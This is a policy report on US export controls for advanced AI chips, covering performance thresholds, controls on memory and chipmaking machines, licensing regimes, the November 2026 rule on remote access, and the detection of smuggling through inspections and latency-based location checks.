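A low threshold also covers ordinary consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,285, slightly more than the A100. The 2023 rules therefore exempted most consumer chips but required notification for the fastest gaming cards. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slower version, the RTX 4090 D.

Broad rules also burden companies that sell nothing of military interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 public comments on its 2022 rules, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answers the general ones and those about chips. One commenter thought that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rules, and that other companies would either break them unknowingly or stop legitimate sales to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that goods from foreign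 suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace excluded American goods. The bureau denied that its rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations.

If the threshold is high, chipmakers have an incentive to design chips just below it, as the H20 shows. The bureau could lower the threshold each time, but each change takes months to prepare, and buyers learn from it what to stock up on. When one commenter asked the bureau to give companies more time before new rules take effect, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. To avoid a rush of purchases, regulators therefore have to act with little warning, which makes mistakes more likely.

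A fixed threshold also becomes more restrictive as chips improve. In 2022 the 4,800 threshold was just below the A100, then a two-year-old chip, whereas the B300 now exceeds it almost twelvefold. The same threshold therefore keeps restricted buyers much further behind the best chips available, and it will cover more and more gaming cards and workstations as their performance rises.

The threshold for controlling chips should rise as the best chips improve if the United States wants to keep China a constant distance behind, but it should fall if the aim is to deny China a particular capability, because better algorithms let the same chip do more each year. American policy has pursued both aims with one set of thresholds, which helps to explain why people who agree on the facts about the H20 and H200 disagree about selling them to China.

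Regular revision is the obvious remedy, and the bureau updated its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in 2026, found no substantive update after December 2024. Regulators can also schedule threshold changes in the rule itself. The January 2025 presumption did this for chips without high-bandwidth memory, raising the 30 billion transistor ceiling to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Such a schedule works only if its drafters predict the pace of progress correctly. Congress is considering a blunter measure, an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, to China. The time limit would at least force a review when the ban expires.

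### Controlling memory and chipmaking machines

Controls on finished chips do not stop a country from making its own, so the United States also restricts memory and the machines that make chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a useful target because so few companies make it. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added paragraph c, which covers HBM sold separately, to the chip entry. The test is again based on density, and the paragraph applies to memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. In practice, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, exporters can generally still sell HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but not HBM2e or anything newer. Paragraph c doesn't cover memory packaged with a processor. In that case, whether the whole chip is controlled depends on the processor's TPP and density.

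This control will probably stop being effective sooner than the controls on machines. Chinese companies already make HBM2 and announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. They can make progress partly because they can still buy much of the equipment they need.

Chipmaking machines are further up the supply chain than finished chips, so controls on them take longer to have an effect, but that effect may last longer. A ban on chip sales affects the next data centre a country builds and leaves installed chips untouched. A country cut off from new machines can keep using those it has, but it struggles to expand production or move to finer circuits. Because the machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, a ban on servicing can also weaken factories that are already running.

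The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for making advanced logic and memory chips, and the bureau added more types of machine in 2023 and 2024. American companies make many of these machines, but other major suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If only the United States had imposed controls, these companies would have gained their American rivals' customers. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to introduce controls of their own. Japan's took effect that July and covered 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch controls followed in September.

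The Dutch government had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. The 2023 controls extended licensing to the better models of an older type, which uses deep ultraviolet light and a film of water between lens and wafer. These immersion machines print coarser patterns than EUV machines. But a factory can still make circuits fine enough for AI chips by exposing the same layer several times, slightly shifted each time, though this costs more and produces more defects. ASML can still sell some immersion machines to China, which is the main gap American legislators now want to close.

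### The foreign direct product rule

Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. American export law also covers foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, often 25%, but an AI chip made by TSMC might contain almost no such parts.

The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by controlling products according to how they were made. It covers a foreign product made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Advanced chip factories all use American equipment, and chip designers depend on American design software. A chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence before TSMC sends it to the customer.

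The bureau wrote a version of the rule for AI chips in 2022, aimed at China, and extended it to more destinations in 2023. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope it gave the AI chip version.

In December 2024 the bureau applied the same principle to foreign chipmaking machines, but it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls. The United States therefore already had the legal power to reach further, but chose not to use it fully against allies whose cooperation it wanted.

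### What the MATCH Act would add

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would put a deadline on that restraint. Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (AIP, 2026). Senator Ricketts, one of the sponsors, argues that existing controls on chipmaking machines rely too much on lists of named companies, which China evades with front companies, and that American rules are stricter than those of allies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the bill would cover immersion lithography, cryogenic etching systems and key components, while letting American and allied chipmakers keep operating their factories in China.

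The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) called for allies to adopt a policy of denial for both exports to the listed factories and servicing there. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) proposed a milder version, with a presumption of denial for exports and a licence requirement for servicing.

Under the June version, officials would have had 90 days to list "chokepoint" machines, considering whether China or another country of concern makes comparable ones in large numbers. Diplomats would meanwhile ask allies to apply controls on those machines to the whole of China. If an ally had not done so after 240 days, extendable once by 60, the United States would impose the controls itself. It could claim authority over any foreign machine containing any controlled American content or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. Officials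 would review the list every year, and the law would expire after five years.

Unlike TPP, this definition would cover a machine because China could not replace it, so the list could shrink as Chinese toolmakers improved, without anyone revising a performance threshold. But deciding whether a Chinese machine is "comparable" takes judgement and good information about Chinese factories, whereas anyone with a specification sheet can calculate TPP.

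The act was not yet law as of 9 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, including a version of the act, on 8 December. The House could vote on the bill within days. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told them that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can currently export to China.

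Opposition comes mainly from allies. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation. In the US, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad and expected it might slip into the next year. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also raises the bill's breadth as an issue.

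The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely ill-advised", and his trade minister went to Washington to lobby against it, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the act threatened €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15–21% of its total 2025 sales, but thought ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere. If Morningstar is right, ASML would lose fairly little while demand stays this strong, and the Dutch objection is mostly about who decides what a Dutch company may export.

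## Deciding who may buy or rent the chips

A performance threshold determines which chips need a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to decide which buyers get a licence. The United States has tried four approaches: refusing whole countries, ranking countries in tiers, judging buyers one by one and attaching conditions, and allowing sales to a rival in return for a share of the price. All four began as controls on chips crossing a border. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad.

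### Refusing a country

The October 2022 rules took the simplest approach. BIS reviewed applications to ship advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, so the applicant had to show why it deserved an exception. Exporters could easily understand this policy, but a Chinese firm could order chips through a subsidiary abroad, for example in Singapore.

In November 2023 BIS therefore began requiring a licence to send controlled chips to any company that is headquartered, or has an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. D:5 is the bureau's list of countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Some exporters evidently lost track of this rule, because in May 2026 BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* to confirm that the licence requirement still covers Chinese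 companies' operations abroad. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the guidance does not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already have.

The headquarters test barred Chinese companies from buying chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, but it left a bigger gap because they could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

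### Ranking countries in tiers

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). Exceptions to the licence requirement sorted countries into three tiers.

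Companies in the top tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies such as Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could buy almost freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the D:5 countries, which the United States would continue to refuse. All other countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier and faced quotas.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

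JD Supra describes two special authorisations that larger data-centre operators could apply for. Companies based in top-tier countries could get a universal authorisation, which let them build in many countries without a separate licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI compute in the United States. A company based in a middle-tier country could get a national authorisation, which allowed it up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 if it met security standards.

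The quotas would have kept most of the world's frontier compute in the United States and allied countries, whatever happened to any single shipment. Buyers would also have known years in advance how much they could get. But the quotas treated every buyer in a country as equally trustworthy, and they put only 10 of the EU's 27 members in the top tier, although goods move freely among all 27.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the rule's breadth in comments to the bureau (SIA (2025)). It rejected the government's assurance that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected, and complained that the worldwide licensing system, with its national quotas, covered mainstream products, including older chips already in use, regardless of the buyer's purpose or the size of the cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence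 Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the regulations 18 months later, in November 2026.

### Licensing buyers one by one

Without quotas, the government negotiated with individual countries and companies. The most important deals were in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

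American officials had worried for years about G42's links to China. Before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia set up in 2025, promised not to buy from Huawei.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents per company, measured by 8-bit speed. G42's allowance is about 4% of the 2 million H100-equivalents that Leicht thought the whole UAE deal might bring.

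Releasing chips in batches gives the United States leverage over the buyer. If G42 lets a forbidden customer use its first 35,000 chips, the government can block further shipments. This may work better than a quota, because a buyer with large plans has a lot to lose, whereas a country would receive its quota however its companies behaved. But the method works only if officials detect a breach and are willing to halt a project in which American companies have also invested. The department published the size of the licences but described the conditions only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the conditions are.

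### Selling to China for a share of the price

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The two companies had made a similar deal that August, agreeing to pay 15% of their revenue from selling weaker chips there. BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of these two, according to Pillsbury. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set its limit of 21,000 to include that chip.

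The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which makes a 25% charge on sales to China legally questionable. The government appears to have avoided this problem by using an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that tariffs on chips with the same performance rose at the same time. The export rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the country for testing, and incurs the tariff, before it can go to China.

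Exporters must also show that the sales will not leave American customers short, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. According to the version in the Federal Register (2026), the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

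Beijing was less eager for the chips than Washington had expected. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. China's leaders want their AI companies to have good chips, but they also want Huawei and other domestic chipmakers to have customers. They also have reason to distrust the American supply, because Washington has changed its export policy several times.

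Very few of those chips seem to have arrived under licence. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late February that the company had not yet earned revenue from licensed H200s and did not know whether China would let them in. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling them and had told investors not to expect any revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Neither source gives the number of H200s delivered, and some may have arrived between February and December.

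### The argument over selling

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has been the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he argued that China should have access to earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly defended sales of the weaker H20, saying that the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers addicted to its technology. Advocates also argue that sales fund American research and slow the development of Chinese substitutes by taking customers away from Huawei.

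Opponents come from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told the same hearing, "Don't send chips to China", and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, has led the effort to ban sales by law. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of BIS's November rule, gives the security case in more detail, warning that models trained on such chips could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

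The revenue argument is weak while chips are scarce. Nvidia's $2.4 billion from China compares with $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August. If other customers will buy everything Nvidia can make, a lost Chinese sale mostly means that another customer gets the chip sooner. The argument would be stronger in a slump, or for a chip that only Chinese customers want.

Whether sales hold back Chinese chipmakers depends on what limits them now. If Huawei could make far more chips but lacked buyers, each H200 sold in China might replace a Huawei chip. But if Huawei is short of factory capacity and memory, it will sell everything it makes, and imported chips will add to China's total. Controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory make the second case more likely for the next few years. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025, Huawei was shipping between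 135,000 and 225,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, so 400,000 H200s would provide as much compute as Huawei ships in roughly two to three quarters.

The advocates have a better case over the longer term. Investors decide whether to build a chip factory based on the demand they expect years from now, and engineers who have always used Nvidia's CUDA software will be reluctant to leave it. A steady supply of good American chips might therefore reduce both investment in Chinese factories and the incentive to switch software. But this requires Chinese companies to believe that the supply will continue, and Beijing to let them rely on it. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it sees dependence on American chips as a danger, so it may keep subsidising domestic chips however many Nvidia is allowed to sell.

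Taking a share of the price also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, 400,000 H200s would bring the government up to $3 billion. The payment does not reduce the security risk, and it makes it harder for the United States to persuade allies such as the Netherlands to give up sales for security reasons.

### How the November 2026 rule controls renting

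Renting was legal because BIS's definition of an export did not cover it. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre outside China could therefore sell computing time to customers who could not legally import its chips.

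The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mostly leaves that definition alone and controls the chips instead. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

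"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At about 15,800 each, that is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The same limit allows 214 of the newer B300s. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72, so two racks fit under the limit and three slightly exceed it. The limit is effectively stricter for newer chips, because a B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, 214 B300s match only about 490 H100s.

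A developer could still do a fair amount with 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips. That is slow but not prohibitive, though it leaves no compute for the experiments before the run or for serving users afterwards. A frontier developer now uses far more compute than DeepSeek-V3 needed, so the limit hinders building a leading model much more than reproducing one from 2024.

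An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds up the compute in linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But the rule does not appear to add up what a Chinese company rents from unrelated operators. A company might rent 700 H100s from each of five operators without any of the operators needing a licence. It would struggle to train one large model across the five sites, but it could run many copies of a finished model on them.

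The rules also cover chips already abroad, including those built into foreign-made servers. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later begins to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. A data centre that was already over the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", so its compliance depends partly on how quickly BIS issues licences.

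BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat. This probably helps Chinese social media and shopping companies with large audiences abroad. The exemption will be hard to police, since a company can use a cluster to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

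The rule also seems not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips in US data centres. It applies to exports and to transfers between or within foreign countries, and these chips have not been exported.

A separate part of the rule covers countries where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now require a licence, whoever the final user is, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporters file reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. American companies are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

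BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from their countries, require more licences, or lower their standing in the American export system. The rule partly revives the Diffusion Rule's approach, since a country's treatment again depends on how far Washington trusts it. However, only a few countries face new restrictions, and there are no published quotas.

### Objections to the rule and its early effects

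BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects industry's main issues to include the 12,000,000 limit and the method of adding up linked data centres. An operator with many sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would defeat much of the purpose of a cloud.

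The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Operators signed contracts with Chinese customers while BIS's published opinion was that computing over a network was not an export. If BIS now treats some of those arrangements as violations, companies will have less reason to trust its guidance.

According to the press release (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they knew of no earlier BIS rule made this way. This raises the question of how much the officials who have to enforce the rule contributed to it.

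The first report of an effect on a Chinese developer concerns Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). The report relies on unnamed sources and describes a worse outcome than the rule requires, since Moonshot could still rent below the limit or from a licensed operator. But it does suggest that rented chips matter a great deal to at least one leading Chinese developer, and that renting remained an important alternative under the older controls on buying chips.

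### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

Presidents have made nearly all of these decisions without Congress. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule and allowed H200 sales to China simply by announcing the changes. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks sponsors in the Senate, would limit the president's freedom to make such decisions alone.

Faisal describes three main provisions of the act. It would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. This restriction would put the November rule's aims into statute, making them harder for a later administration to abandon.

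The ban would change little at first, because a B300's TPP of 56,000 is already far above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. It would mainly stop the president from approving Blackwell sales as part of a trade deal, the way he approved H200 sales. The 30-day window would matter more for the H200, which the ban does not cover. Congress has a similar window for large arms sales, but it has never blocked a sale that way, because the president can veto its resolution. If the chip window works the same way, it will mostly cause delay and publicity.

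In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a related measure that Banks had backed, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Banks got the Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Opponents again wanted to keep chip exports out of the bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for a defence bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. This time the leaders of both chambers agreed to include the act, and Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December.

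The fiscal 2027 defence bill had not become law as of 9 December 2026. The text released on 8 December, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was due before the House Rules Committee the next day. Both chambers still had to vote on it before it could go to the president. Techkoll relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was likely to pass the export controls within days. It also relays a concern that tying the bill to a temporary spending measure could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

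## Finding chips that were diverted

Chips are diverted when they go to a buyer, place or use that the licence or the law forbids. BIS decides whether to license a sale largely on what the exporter and the buyer tell it. Officials can't tell from the application alone whether those statements are true, so they need other evidence to detect diversion.

### What an enforcer can observe

Investigators usually start with sales records. Nvidia knows which chips it has sold and to whom, but its customer is often a server maker, which may sell to a distributor, which sells to a data centre. Nvidia's records therefore may not show who ends up with the chips. Sellers also have little commercial reason to question a large order closely.

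Customs data cover declared shipments from all sellers and can reveal odd patterns, such as a country importing far more servers than its data centres could hold. But the data depend on what shippers declare, and most customs categories are too broad to distinguish servers with controlled chips from those without. They can also be hard to reconcile with other figures. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2% of revenue. Multinational companies often handle invoices in Singapore for equipment they use elsewhere, so the gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling, although some observers found it suspicious.

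An inspector inside a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the racks with the sales records. A small sample can be enough to detect missing chips. If 5% of a site's chips are missing and inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random from those records, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. However, inspectors need the host government's consent, and they learn only what was there on the day. Chips may be moved after the visit, and a missing chip may just be away for repair.

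A chip on a network can also send signals that reveal roughly where it is whenever someone requests them. This is much cheaper than an inspection, but it doesn't work if the chip is switched off or disconnected.

Knowing exactly where a chip is would not show who is using it. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, an operator can break the law by renting a chip to a prohibited customer even when the chip is in the building where it should be.

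### How many chips go astray

The most widely cited estimate, from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS inferred this from reported cases and other indirect signs of the market's size because it had no direct count, so the width of the range is more informative than the median.

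At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.2 billion. If they were all as fast as an H100, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei shipped in one quarter in late 2025. That would be a valuable addition to China's supply, but well short of what Chinese companies could buy without export controls.

A newer figure suggests a similar pace. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. In May, Jensen Huang had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips.

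American prosecutors clearly disagree. Under the second Trump administration they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Three of the cases show how much they vary in size:

- In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over several shipments, the first two of which allegedly took a total of 400 A100s to China. The defendants had allegedly received about $3.9 million from China.
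- In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced a case over H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.
- In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

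The New York case accounts for most of the total value. A server with eight advanced chips costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $510 million would buy about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one group moved about as many chips in a few weeks of 2025 as CNAS's lower estimate for all of 2024. That estimate therefore looks too low, at least for 2025.

Cases outside the United States also point to large shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, they would hold about 7,300 chips.

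Prosecutions are a poor guide to how many chips are diverted, because they cover only the schemes that investigators found and could prove. A rise in charges may mean more smuggling or better policing.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The most prominent suspected case has produced no charges. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to an October 2025 *New York Times* report. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

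The reason the case changed hands is disputed. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the *New York Times* reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and cited the agreement of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials responded that the senior officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the investigation.

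The case became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after allegations of extramarital affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). A later Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), names Alice Huang as one of the women in the alleged affairs and says she is accused of ties with Beijing. As of mid-November, the Justice Department had not determined whether she worked for Chinese intelligence, according to 黃. Beijing rejected the spying allegations, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country's authorities had questioned and released her because they found no basis for prosecution.

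Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, days after its chair said it did not intend to (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The content of that input is not public. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang.

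Also on 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing is based on a "significant risk" of diversion and does not find that any occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted controlled chips. Megaspeed also denies breaking the law and has hired an American law firm to lead what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) describes as a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs.

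For export controls, the important question is whether the chips Megaspeed bought are where they should be. An affair between two executives, even if real, is not evidence that a chip went to China. Officials visited the company in June 2025, and 17 months later the government still publicly described the problem as a risk.

### How location verification works

Automatic location checks could answer that question faster. They rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. The procedure has five steps:

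1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
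5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. For a round trip of t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres is therefore at most

d = 200 × t / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If part of the route used radio, which travels at almost 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be closer to 1,500 km. Either way, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

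Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to respond. A chip 400 km away might reply in 8 milliseconds instead of the theoretical 4, which would prove only that it was within 800 km. That is enough to show that a chip is outside China if the server is in Singapore, but not if it is in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. An operator in Hanoi would need a server close by and a reply in under 2 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to about a third of a millisecond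 of round-trip time.

A successful location check shows that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance of the server at a certain moment. The result is reliable only if the key has stayed secret and the server reports accurately. The check does not identify the building, the owner or the user. It also does not show what the chip is computing, and monitoring that would require different hardware.

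A failed check proves even less, since the chip may be broken, offline or on a slow connection. But if 40% of the chips at one site fail to respond, compared with 2% at most other sites, inspectors know where to go first. This only works if someone compares the responses with a full list of the chips sold. Otherwise a diverted chip that never responds would go unnoticed.

### What Nvidia offers and what Congress may require

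Nvidia introduced optional location-checking software in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use the tool, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It combines response times with other server data and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

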